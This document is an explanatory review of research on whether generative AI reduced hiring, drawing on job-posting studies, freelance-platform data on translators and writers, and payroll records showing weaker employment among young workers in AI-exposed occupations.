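On present evidence, the New York analysis gives good reason to doubt that AI caused all of the relative decline, especially the early part. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect within industries that grew in 2024, which is roughly what Dodini and Smith found. They estimated that AI reduced total postings in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. Such estimates depend on an assumption about how AI affected postings for work it can't do, the simplest being that it left them unchanged. Even if the 1.8% estimate is right, it would explain little of the slowdown,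 since national job openings fell by 38% between March 2022 and December 2024.

### What else happened in 2022

The Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet looked for the turning point in 238 million US job postings from Lightcast. They divided occupations into fifths by theoretical exposure to AI. Postings in the most exposed fifth peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, and fell sharply for the rest of the year.

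They argue that higher interest rates hit these occupations hardest. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth, were in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, which they consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. Postings for exposed occupations had also fallen further than others in the slowdown of early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason. Google sells AI and has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the peak fits the New York Fed's finding.

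Frank and colleagues tested the same explanation using unemployment insurance claims. When they left interest rates out of their model, the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations seemed to rise strongly after ChatGPT's release. The effect of the release was no longer statistically significant once they let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates. Researchers who use an event study starting in November 2022 can therefore attribute to ChatGPT the effects of interest-rate rises that began eight months earlier.

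Frank and colleagues' model can't perfectly separate the effects of interest rates and AI use, because both rose in 2023. But they followed claims until October 2025, and the later data help separate the two because the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024 while AI use kept growing.

Interest rates can't fully explain the New York Fed's results either, because Audoly and colleagues found that the gap began to open before 2022, when rates first rose. Restaurants, warehouses and other employers with few exposed jobs were hiring heavily as the pandemic eased, which would have made exposed occupations fall behind even if demand for them hadn't dropped.

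Sweden offers a similar test, since its central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. That gap is about as long as in the United States, so the Swedish data make it no easier to separate the effects of interest rates and AI. According to a ProMarket analysis of Swedish job postings, monetary policy explains the overall decline, but generative AI is changing who gets hired.

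Some researchers avoid the turning point by starting their analysis after it. In *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?*, Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025) saw a break in Indeed's postings index around June 2022 and began their statistical tests that month. They found that online discussion of language models rose one to seven months before postings and hiring changed. But starting in June 2022 leaves only five months of data before ChatGPT's release, too few to show whether a trend was already under way.

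### Comparing occupations that are equally exposed

If exposed occupations are also the ones most sensitive to interest rates, it makes sense to compare them with each other. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank working paper by Liu, Wang and Yu (2025), does this with American job postings. It scores each occupation's exposure (how useful generative AI is for its tasks) and substitution risk (how likely employers are to replace its workers with AI), then compares occupations with similar exposure but different substitution risk.

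Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect than either Federal Reserve bank did. By mid-2025, postings in occupations with above-median substitution scores had fallen by an average of 12% relative to the others. The gap grew from 6% in the first year after ChatGPT's release to 18% in the third, though their data cover only about half of that third year. In administrative support, the decline was 40%. They found no significant difference between the two groups' trends before the release, so their comparison passes the test that the New York Fed's failed.

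This is the strongest evidence from postings that AI reduced demand, but it depends on the substitution score capturing only AI. Clerical work may not meet this condition, because employers in the World Economic Forum's survey expected digitalisation in general to reduce it. If online forms and self-service software replaced some clerks after 2022, that loss would appear in the comparison as an effect of AI. A 40% loss in under three years also seems very fast for a technology most firms had not yet adopted.

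The 12% is also a relative figure, so it doesn't mean that AI eliminated 12% of postings, even in the more substitutable half of occupations.

### Whether junior jobs fared worse

The World Bank study found especially large falls in postings that didn't require an advanced degree (18%) or extensive experience (20%). Studies of payroll records, covered in a later section, also found job losses among young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

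Audoly and colleagues ran a second event study on only the occupations highly exposed to AI, comparing postings for junior and senior roles. The difference between the two went up and down without a clear trend, whereas junior postings should have fallen behind after 2022 if AI were replacing beginners in particular. Iscenko and Curto Millet likewise found that junior and senior postings in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and that junior postings stabilised sooner.

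The definition of "junior" could explain part of this conflict. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) reports that Lightcast labels a posting junior or senior only if its title or text contains clear words about seniority, and labels all the rest intermediate. An advertisement for a "customer service agent, no experience needed" might therefore not count as junior. In the paper's sample of 9.4 million postings, 7% were labeled junior, 6% senior and 87% intermediate.

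If the New York Fed used the same labels, its comparison left out most postings, including many that beginners could apply for. The World Bank study used experience requirements, which probably identify entry-level jobs better. The parallel fall in junior and senior postings is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although it does count against a sudden collapse in jobs that employers explicitly advertise as junior.

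### Firms that adopted AI

The studies above compare occupations. Liu and Webber at the Federal Reserve Board asked whether firms and industries that had adopted AI went on to advertise fewer jobs of any kind. (This is Jessica Liu, not Yan Liu of the World Bank study.) Their equation was:

y(i,t) = α + β × adoption(i,t−k) + γX(i) + month effect(t) + error

Here y is the logarithm of firm i's new postings in month t. Adoption is measured k months earlier, with k set to 1, 3, 6 or 12, because nobody knows how soon AI would change hiring. X stands either for fixed characteristics, such as the firm's industry and state, or for the firm itself. The month effect removes seasonal swings and economy-wide changes. If adopting AI reduces hiring, β should be negative.

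They measured adoption by industry with the Census Bureau's business survey, using data on 72 industries from September 2023 to November 2025. Seven of the eight estimates of β were positive, but only one was statistically significant. The estimates are also imprecise. For current AI use, measured six months earlier, β was −0.03 with a standard error of 0.19. The 95% range is about −0.40 to 0.34, so adoption that is ten percentage points higher could be associated with anything from 4% fewer postings to 3% more. This doesn't rule out an effect like the Dallas Fed's.

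For adoption by firm, they used the share of each firm's earlier postings that asked for experience with AI or machine learning. This gave them over a million firms and more precise results:

| Months since adoption was measured | β, all firms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 0.056 |
| 6 | 0.028 |
| 12 | −0.0002 |

The positive values look larger than they are, because β describes a firm that goes from no AI postings to nothing but AI postings. On average, only 1.6% of a firm's postings asked for AI skills:

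0.082 × 0.016 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

Adoption was associated with at most 0.13% more job postings, and with no increase after a year. Liu and Webber call these estimates null effects and don't claim that AI caused even the small increase.

The main weakness is their measure of adoption. A law firm that gives every paralegal a chatbot but never mentions AI in a job advertisement counts as not having adopted it. In 2025, 5.5% of firms had posted an AI job, while about 10% told the Census Bureau that they used AI. The measure also picks out firms hiring AI specialists, which may be expanding for other reasons, and their growth could hide losses that AI causes elsewhere in the firm. A short burst of hiring would produce the pattern in the table, a positive link that fades over a year.

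Dodini and Smith found that more exposed firms cut their total postings, which seems to contradict Liu and Webber's findings. But an exposed firm doesn't necessarily count as having adopted AI under Liu and Webber's definition. For example, a call-centre company has many jobs that AI can automate but may never advertise for a machine learning engineer. Liu and Webber's data also start ten months after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether postings fell in the first months after the release or were already falling before it.

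Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, suggest another way both results could hold. They found that AI reduced demand for exposed occupations but also made adopting firms more productive, which led them to hire more people overall. To separate the effect of adoption from other causes of growth, they used the universities where firms had traditionally recruited. Some of those universities later produced many AI specialists, which made adoption cheaper for firms that already hired there.

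### The same question in 41 countries

In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) also inferred adoption from job advertisements, using those for jobs that involved generative AI. To try to account for growing firms both adopting AI and hiring more, they compared foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI with similar affiliates of other companies. Their data covered 1.25 billion postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries.

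A German subsidiary of an American company may get AI tools because its parent has adopted them, regardless of how its own business is doing. If so, changes in its workforce are more likely to come from AI than from local conditions. The method still depends on the parent not changing its subsidiaries in other ways at the same time, such as by reorganising them worldwide.

Junior workers made up a smaller share of staff at affiliates of AI-adopting companies than at the comparison affiliates, mainly because senior employment grew, not because junior employment fell. Chandar and Klein Teeselink also found tentative signs that total employment grew modestly. Their results apply to multinational companies, which may have more money to expand than small local firms.

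### Fewer exposed jobs, or rewritten ones

Most of these studies give each occupation a fixed exposure score. But an employer who uses AI for first drafts might keep advertising for copywriters and ask them to spend more time interviewing clients. A count of copywriter postings would not show this change.

Wang and colleagues used the text of 9.4 million American job postings from January 2021 to June 2025 to test whether employers were advertising fewer jobs that AI can do. One language model listed the tasks in each posting, and another labelled how far AI could speed up each task. The labels, which follow Eloundou and colleagues' E0, E1 and E2, were used to give each posting a score between 0 and 1. The average score peaked at 0.415 in early 2022 and fell to 0.378 in 2023.

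They then sorted postings by occupation, industry and seniority, and compared each period with 2021. Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer of the exposed jobs, because they rewrite those jobs, or because both change together. An example with two jobs shows how the calculation works:

| | Share of postings, 2021 | Exposure, 2021 | Share of postings, later | Exposure, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
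| Copywriter | 50% | 0.80 | 40% | 0.70 |
| Electrician | 50% | 0.10 | 60% | 0.10 |
| Average exposure | | 0.45 | | 0.34 |

Average exposure falls by 0.11, which splits into three parts:

- Hiring moved between jobs, with exposure kept at its 2021 level: (−0.10 × 0.80) + (0.10 × 0.10) = −0.07
- Jobs rewritten, with shares of postings kept at their 2021 level: 0.50 × (−0.10) = −0.05
- Interaction, because both changed at once: (−0.10) × (−0.10) = +0.01

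The interaction is positive here because the copywriting postings that disappeared would have become less exposed to AI anyway, so losing them lowers average exposure by less.

Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of the change from the third quarter of 2023 onwards to hiring that moved between jobs, 39.5% to rewritten jobs and 8.5% to the interaction. They ignored plus and minus signs when calculating these percentages, so the figures are shares of all the movement, and not exactly shares of the decline. In the example, the three parts add up to 0.13 without their signs, so moved hiring would count as 0.07/0.13, or 54%, even though it equals 64% of the net fall of 0.11.

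Moved hiring accounted for 71% of the change among senior postings and 60% among junior ones. Among intermediate postings, moved hiring and rewritten jobs contributed almost equally.

Average exposure fell by less than 4% overall, from 0.404 before ChatGPT's release to 0.389 after it. The method describes what changed but can't show that AI was the cause. Average exposure had peaked before ChatGPT came out, and senior hiring began moving away from exposed jobs in the second quarter of 2022, when interest rates were rising. Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation within each sector to remove the effect of shifts away from technology and finance. The effect of hiring moving to less exposed jobs shrank but didn't disappear, while the effect of rewritten jobs stayed about the same.

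Interest rates are a harder way to explain why employers rewrote job descriptions, since a firm that can't afford to expand has no obvious reason to change what a copywriter does. But an advertisement's wording can change even when the job doesn't. The experiment in the previous section found that AI-drafted postings tend to be more generic, and a vaguer description could lead a language model to score the same job differently.

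In *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills*, Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) looked at how employers rewrote jobs when they began asking for generative AI skills. They compared these jobs with others in seven million postings from 595 large American companies, before and after ChatGPT's release. Social skills' share of all the skills listed fell by 3.4%, although many people had expected employers to emphasize social skills such as teamwork more once AI took over analytical work.

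Social skills made up a smaller share of the skills in the advertisements because employers added skills from finance, human resources and law, not because they listed fewer social skills. They added them mostly to non-managers' jobs outside those departments. Gulati and colleagues think AI may let these employees handle paperwork they once passed to specialists. If so, the drop in demand would show up in postings for the specialists' jobs, which never mention AI.

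### Evidence from late 2026

Two recent studies suggest that AI's effect on job postings continued after 2024. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) links Lightcast postings to firms' exposure to agentic AI. More exposed firms increased their total postings more slowly. The slowdown was in advertisements for jobs where workers weren't expected to use AI tools, with little change in the rest.

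*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) studies established firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, so it doesn't rely on ChatGPT's release date. Technical postings and hires fell within a year of adoption, and hiring shifted away from entry-level workers. Postings stayed online for as long as before, which suggests that they fell because firms wanted fewer people, not because the time taken to fill vacancies had changed. The number of people leaving didn't change noticeably, and neither did the total number of technical staff, because a year's hires were few compared with existing staff.

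## What happened to freelance work that AI can do

On freelance platforms such as Upwork, where clients hire people for individual projects, writers and translators lost work within months of ChatGPT's release, and the most exposed freelancers were still losing work in early 2026. The results for web developers conflict. These platforms provide some of the clearest evidence that AI reduced demand for human work, but they account for a tiny share of employment.

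### Why platforms could react so quickly

Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* argues that early use of AI may not show up in ordinary employment statistics, because employment contracts are rigid and AI can do only some of an employee's tasks. A company that employs a copywriter, for example, usually has to give notice before ending the job, and it also pays the copywriter to attend meetings, answer emails and deal with clients.

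Clients on Upwork can hire a freelancer for a job as small as a single product description. For each job, they can compare what freelancers charge with the price of a chatbot, and they can switch to ChatGPT just by not posting the next one. "There is little friction in this marketplace," Xiang Hui, who co-wrote one of the first studies, said in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023).

### Four early studies

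*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) and *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) tracked individual freelancers. *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) and *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) counted clients' job posts. The first study used data from Upwork, and the other three did not name their platforms. All four compared changes in affected and less affected work after the AI tools came out.

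| Study | Data for ChatGPT comparison | Affected work | Comparison work | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | January 2022–April 2023 | Writing and editing | Less affected occupations | Jobs −2%, earnings −5.2% |
| Same study | – | Design, image editing and art | Less affected occupations | Jobs −2.1%, earnings −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | July 2021–July 2023 | Writing, software and engineering | Data entry, video and audio | Posts −21% |
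| Same study | – | Graphic design and 3D modelling | Data entry, video and audio | Posts −17% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | January 2021–September 2023 | Skills that AI can replace | Skills that AI doesn't affect | Posts −25% |
| Qiao and colleagues | May 2022–October 2023 | Translation | Construction design | Jobs −9.0%, earnings −29.7% |
| Same study | May 2022–October 2023 | Web development | Construction design | Jobs +6.4%, earnings +66.5% |

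The timing supports AI as the cause. Hui, Demirci, Qiao and their colleagues found no clear gap opening between their comparison groups before the AI tools came out. In the New York Fed's national comparison, a gap was already opening by then.

Image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney offer a second test, because they came out several months before ChatGPT and affected different people. By the time ChatGPT was released, job posts for image work had fallen by about 13% relative to the comparison work. But the image tools came out between April and September 2022, when interest rates were also rising, so the image results alone can't rule out a wider slowdown as the cause.

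### What the percentages mean

Most freelancers had no new work in a given month, so Hui and colleagues used a scale that resembles a logarithm but can handle zeros. Changes on that scale correspond to percentages only when the numbers are well above zero, so their 2% figure, though much smaller than the other results, doesn't mean that writers took 2% fewer jobs.

Their more detailed results suggest a larger fall. Writers' chance of starting any job in a month dropped by 1.2 percentage points, which Hui and colleagues put at about 10% of its earlier level. Those who did find work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Multiplying the two gives the overall change:

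0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86

Writers took roughly 14% fewer jobs. The fall would be 11% if their earlier chance of finding work was 18%, the average for the whole sample.

Qiao and colleagues' earnings figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The researchers used logarithms of monthly earnings, but freelancers had no new work in their main field in about four months out of five. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers presumably added a small amount to every figure. Going from nothing to $500 then counts as an enormous increase, and its size depends on whether earnings are measured in dollars or cents. The 66.5% rise is therefore better evidence that more web developers found work than of how much more they earned.

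The 21% fall in posts depends on the choice of comparison work. In the 2024 working-paper version, Demirci and colleagues give the average number of weekly posts per country on a logarithmic scale. Converting the changes after ChatGPT's release into percentages gives:

| Type of work | Change in posts |
|---|---|
| Writing | −39% |
| Software, app and web development | −30% |
| Engineering | −21% |
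| Data entry | −21% |
| Video services | −7% |
| Audio services | −7% |

Demirci and colleagues call the last three types "manual-intensive" and use them as the comparison group. These types fell by about 12% on average. Relative to that average, writing fell by 30% and software by 21%. Relative to data entry alone, writing fell by 22% and software by 11%, while engineering did not fall.

Neither comparison is clearly fairer. AI can do some data entry, so comparing writing with data entry may hide part of AI's effect. Video work may have held up for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, in which case comparing writing with video would exaggerate the effect. Writing fell furthest in both comparisons, so the evidence of an effect is stronger for writing than for software or engineering.

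### Short jobs, beginners and experts

Teutloff and colleagues sorted more than three million posts into 116 groups of related skills. With the help of an AI model, they labelled 12 groups as substitutable (AI could replace the freelancer), 59 as complementary and 45 as unaffected.

Job posts for skills that AI can replace fell by 7% in absolute terms. The 25% decline is relative to posts for unaffected skills, which implies that those posts grew by about 24% (0.93 ÷ 0.75 = 1.24). Most of the gap therefore came from growth in other freelance work that writers and translators did not share.

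The relative decline was concentrated in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Posts for writing "About us" pages fell by 59%, and posts for translation between Western European languages fell by 23%. Posts for skills that complement AI showed no overall change, but the change varied widely between skills. Posts for machine learning rose by 24%, and posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled.

In fields where AI complements human work, clients posted fewer jobs for novices. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that companies' own junior staff may have used AI to do work that once went to inexperienced freelancers.

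Experience offered writers and translators little protection. Hui and colleagues found that freelancers with strong records lost at least as much work as others, and perhaps more. Qiao and colleagues found that jobs fell by about 14% for experienced translators and 4% for less experienced ones. If a chatbot's translation is good enough for the client, a long record of good translations is worth less. Experienced translators may also have seen the threat sooner and started leaving the platform.

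### How one tool could have opposite effects

To explain why translators lost work while web developers gained it, Qiao and colleagues modelled freelancers competing to sell the same service. AI lowers the freelancers' costs, so they can offer more work at a given price. But it also lets some clients do without a freelancer, which reduces what clients will pay.

Let *a* be the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, and *c* the freelancer's cost of doing the job without AI. Then:

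cost per job = (1 − a) × c

price = S(a) − b × total jobs sold

S(a) is the highest price at which anyone would still hire a freelancer, and it falls as AI improves. The constant *b* measures how quickly the price falls as freelancers sell more jobs. With *n* freelancers, each one sells:

q = [S(a) − (1 − a)c] / [b(n + 1)]

The number of jobs therefore depends on the gap between S(a) and freelancers' costs. Freelancers gain from better AI as long as their costs fall faster than S(a). Qiao and colleagues use the term "inflection point" for the point beyond which better AI hurts them instead.

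Suppose a job costs a freelancer $60 without AI, and S(a) = 100 − 80a²:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest price, S(a) | Freelancer's cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| 25% | $95 | $45 | $50 |
| 50% | $80 | $30 | $50 |
| 75% | $55 | $15 | $40 |
| 100% | $20 | $0 | $20 |

Freelancers do best when AI can do 37.5% of their tasks. Beyond that point, each improvement in AI reduces their work, and above 75% they have less work than they had without AI. ChatGPT could therefore help web developers if it did 25% of their tasks, but hurt translators if it did 90% of theirs.

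The turning point follows from an assumption that clients abandon freelancers slowly at first and then faster. Qiao and colleagues justify this by arguing that users recommend AI to one another and that companies build specialised software as AI improves. But the model doesn't predict where the turning point lies in any occupation, so either a first gain or a first loss in any market is consistent with it. It would be contradicted if further improvements in AI helped freelancers in a market where better AI had already started to hurt them.

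### Testing the account on translation and web development

Translation fits the model well. ChatGPT could do most of a typical translation job, and translators' losses grew from about 7% of jobs in January 2023 to 12% in October.

Qiao and colleagues also estimated separate effects for ChatGPT's first release and for GPT-4, the more capable model released in March 2023, in 13 markets. Three markets lost work both times, six gained both times, and four gained and then lost. This fits the paper's economic model, which predicts that no market will lose work and then gain it. But the evidence is weak, because only the three markets that lost work at first could have contradicted that prediction, and only two of the four reversals were statistically distinguishable from zero, at a lenient threshold.

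The evidence that ChatGPT helped freelance web developers is weaker. A gain is plausible, because ChatGPT could check code and suggest functions but clients still needed someone to plan and build the whole site. American web developers, who probably had better access to ChatGPT, gained more than those elsewhere. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) treats the contrast with translation as evidence that technical work benefits from AI.

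However, ten of the 13 markets gained relative to construction design, and photographers gained the most, at 24%. ChatGPT can hardly have made photographers that much more productive. A likelier explanation is that construction design was declining for its own reasons, perhaps because high interest rates discouraged building, and this made other markets appear to grow. Relative to photographers, web developers lost about 14% of their jobs:

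1.064 / 1.239 = 0.86

This calculation is rough because Qiao and colleagues matched each market with a different set of construction designers, but it brings their result closer to the fall in software posts that Demirci and colleagues found. Translators lost work relative to either comparison group, so the evidence that AI reduced demand for translation is much stronger than the evidence that it increased demand for web development.

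If web developers did gain at first, the model implies that better AI would eventually hurt them. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a report by OpenAI and Upwork staff, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) found that web development's share of Upwork posts fell by 1.98 percentage points, to 5.2%, between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. This was the largest fall of any category. But mobile development's share rose by 2.27 points. AI can write code for both, so the model alone doesn't explain why their shares moved in opposite directions.

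### Whether the losses lasted

Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers who were active in 2022 in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*. Their data cover 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in translation, the category most exposed to AI, fell 7.0% relative to work with no exposure. In the last four quarters of the data, the gap was 9.6%.

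These figures probably understate the losses. About half of the quarterly observations were zero, which causes the same problem as in Hui and colleagues' study. Siddiq and Zhang also couldn't see freelancers who had closed their accounts, and translators who gave up entirely may have been among them.

In exposed categories, education, experience and past reviews also became less useful for predicting who got work, while price became more useful, and work shifted towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang attribute this to clients expecting AI to even out the quality of the results. Freelancers can use AI to work faster, but clients can use the same tools instead of hiring them, according to *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers.

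Writing did not recover either. Chin and colleagues found that Upwork posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as all Upwork posts between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. They also compared 63 categories of work with how much people used ChatGPT for each. In 43 categories the pattern fitted substitution, with those where ChatGPT use was heavy losing share on Upwork and those where it was light gaining share. Another 14 lost share despite light use, and six gained share despite heavy use, so ChatGPT use alone is a poor guide to what will happen in a particular field.

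### From freelance contracts to ordinary jobs

Platform work is a very small part of all work. Demirci and colleagues cite an estimate that 8.5 million people had found work through freelance platforms by 2020, including 2.3 million who worked on them full-time. That is about 0.3% and 0.07% of the world's 3.3 billion workers. Even a severe loss of freelance writing work might not show up in national employment figures.

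Only about a quarter of the job posts in Demirci and colleagues' data led to a contract, so fewer posts did not necessarily mean fewer contracts. But Qiao and colleagues found that the total number of filled jobs also fell, by 24% in business writing and 18% in language tutoring and interpreting, relative to construction design.

A lost contract is also not necessarily a lost job, because a translator may find clients elsewhere, or a client who met a writer on Upwork may start hiring that writer directly. The platforms' records don't show either change. Hui and colleagues cite evidence that freelancers rarely work on several platforms and that online and offline hiring are poor substitutes for each other, so moves off the platform probably don't explain most of the decline. Freelancers can also lose work without any change in a company's payroll, for example when a marketing employee uses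 ChatGPT to write product descriptions that a freelancer used to write.

Hui and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over to traditional employment, where jobs last longer and combine many tasks. A freelancer who sells only first drafts can lose all of that income to a chatbot, while a staff copywriter has other work to do. The freelance studies show that many clients will stop buying writing that AI can produce, but they don't show whether an employer would cut a job.

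## Checking whether people lost jobs or were not hired

Two years after ChatGPT's release, researchers in the United States and Denmark found no sign that AI had reduced total employment. But American payroll records showed employers hiring fewer people in their early twenties for the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers still disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

Job postings and freelance contracts show what employers and clients want. To find out whether people lost jobs or were never hired, researchers need records of who was employed, in which occupation and at what age.

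### Total employment

In an early study, *Tracking Employment in AI-Exposed Jobs* (2025), the Stanford economist Bharat Chandar used the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate to compare employment growth in occupations more and less exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that the two groups hardly differed overall, but that the survey had too few young respondents to measure changes in their employment. A review by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) cites three more studies using the same survey that found small changes at most.

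A rough calculation shows how large an effect this survey could miss. It covers about 47,000 employed people a month, or 9,400 in each fifth of the workforce if researchers divide workers evenly by exposure. Comparing the growth of the top and bottom fifths between two months takes four counts, each with its own sampling error. For a simple random sample, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(4 / 9,400) = 0.04, or 4%

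If 7% of workers are aged 22 to 25, each fifth contains only about 660 of them:

1.96 × √(4 / 660) = 0.15, or 15%

Averaging over many months narrows both margins, though the survey returns to the same households, so each month adds less new information.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, worked with Brookings on a different test. They tracked the occupational mix, which is the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share in highly exposed occupations should shrink. The shares of workers with high, medium and low exposure stayed steady over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. Exposed occupations also did not account for a growing share of the unemployed. The mix changed slightly faster than it had after computers and the internet arrived, but Nolan (2025) reported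 that most of the shifts were already under way in 2021.

The researchers acknowledged that their method could overlook small, early effects of AI on jobs, though they were confident of noticing much larger ones. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

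### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

An occupation's exposure score doesn't show which employers use AI, so in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers in Denmark. They ran two surveys with the national statistics office, in late 2023 and late 2024, and invited 115,000 people to each. The invitations went to people in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, office clerks and software developers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the second survey. The researchers matched the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024. They then compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots came out.

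Users' earnings and hours changed no differently from other workers'. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%, or about 45 minutes of a 37-hour week. The original version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), had ruled out effects larger than 1%. There was also no effect among daily users or people who reported large productivity gains.

Workers' answers suggest that this is because most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office work.

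The comparison of workers follows people who already had jobs, so it can't show who was never hired. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also compared workplaces. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark, as in the United States, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Hiring and departures didn't differ between the two groups either. This is some of the best evidence against AI as the cause of the decline, because it is based on what employers did with AI rather than what AI could do in theory.

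Comparing workplaces that promoted chatbots with those that did not could miss important effects on jobs. Even at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them on the job and 7% used them daily. If managers at both kinds of workplace found that they needed fewer beginners, the comparison would show no difference. It would also miss jobs that disappeared at one firm because a competitor had adopted AI.

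### The ADP payroll records

The clearest sign of harm to a particular group comes from the records of ADP, the American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the latest version of the study, uses records from January 2021 to June 2026. It covers 3.5 to 5 million people a month, all full-time workers under 70 at firms that appear in the data every month. The 2025 version had 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 a month, compared with only a few thousand in the national household survey.

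They ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' beta score, using GPT-4's labels, and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment across all ages grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. Like the household surveys, the payroll records therefore show no widespread loss of jobs.

ADP has job titles for only about 70% of workers. For the 2026 version, the researchers filled in many of the missing titles from the same person's earlier or later records. They found the same pattern with and without this step, but the decline was larger with it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth, employment fell 12% with the missing titles filled in and 8% without.

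### Working out the 19% gap

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. Dividing one by the other gives the kept-pace gap:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell by 11%. That put it 19% below where it would have been had it grown as fast as in less exposed occupations. The 19% figure isn't the share of young workers who lost their jobs, since part of the gap comes from employment growth in the less exposed occupations.

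The two groups may also have affected each other. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may become a shop supervisor, which lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. The exposed occupations had 57% of the age group's jobs in November 2022, so total employment at ages 22 to 25 changed very little:

0.57 × 0.89 + 0.43 × 1.10 = 0.98

If both groups had shrunk by that same 2%, exposed employment would have ended at 0.98 of its starting level instead of 0.89. Measured against that, the shortfall is only 9%:

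0.89 / 0.98 = 0.91

Both percentages describe the same 11% fall, and neither is an estimate of how many jobs AI displaced.

Older workers in the same occupations did much better. In the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, employment at ages 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. By September 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, while older developers' employment had grown. Among home health aides, whose work AI can hardly do, employment has grown most for the youngest workers, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026).

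A loss on this scale is easy to miss in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and just over half of them were in the exposed occupations. An 11% fall in that group removes at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, so the Yale lab could correctly report a stable occupational mix even as employment fell among these young workers.

The study's headline figure was 13% in August 2025, 16% that November and 19% a year after the first version. The first two figures can't be compared with the third because they came from a statistical model that allowed for changes in each firm's overall employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, report that the simple measure behind the third figure was already at 15% in July 2025, so the gap widened by four percentage points in 11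 months.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

In the ADP records, the share of young workers leaving their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in barely exposed ones. If employers had been replacing young staff with AI, departures should have risen. Hiring rates fell everywhere, but fell further for young people in exposed occupations. Base salaries followed similar paths regardless of workers' age or exposure, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

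Iscenko and Curto Millet, the Google economists who studied job postings, argue that a general hiring slowdown would produce this pattern even if AI had no effect. They imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where employers stop hiring for a year but lay nobody off. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter. Every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues replace those who age out of it.

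The age pattern alone can't show that AI is replacing beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where a pause in graduate recruitment should matter less. They also found no meaningful change in how fast people aged out of the group.

The ageing argument is even weaker for later data. People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were mostly under 22 when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a hiring freeze that year can't have kept them out of exposed occupations. Hiring in those occupations must have stayed weak for years afterwards. At the end of 2024, the earlier slowdown could still explain much of the gap, because about half of the age group had already been 22 or older when ChatGPT came out.

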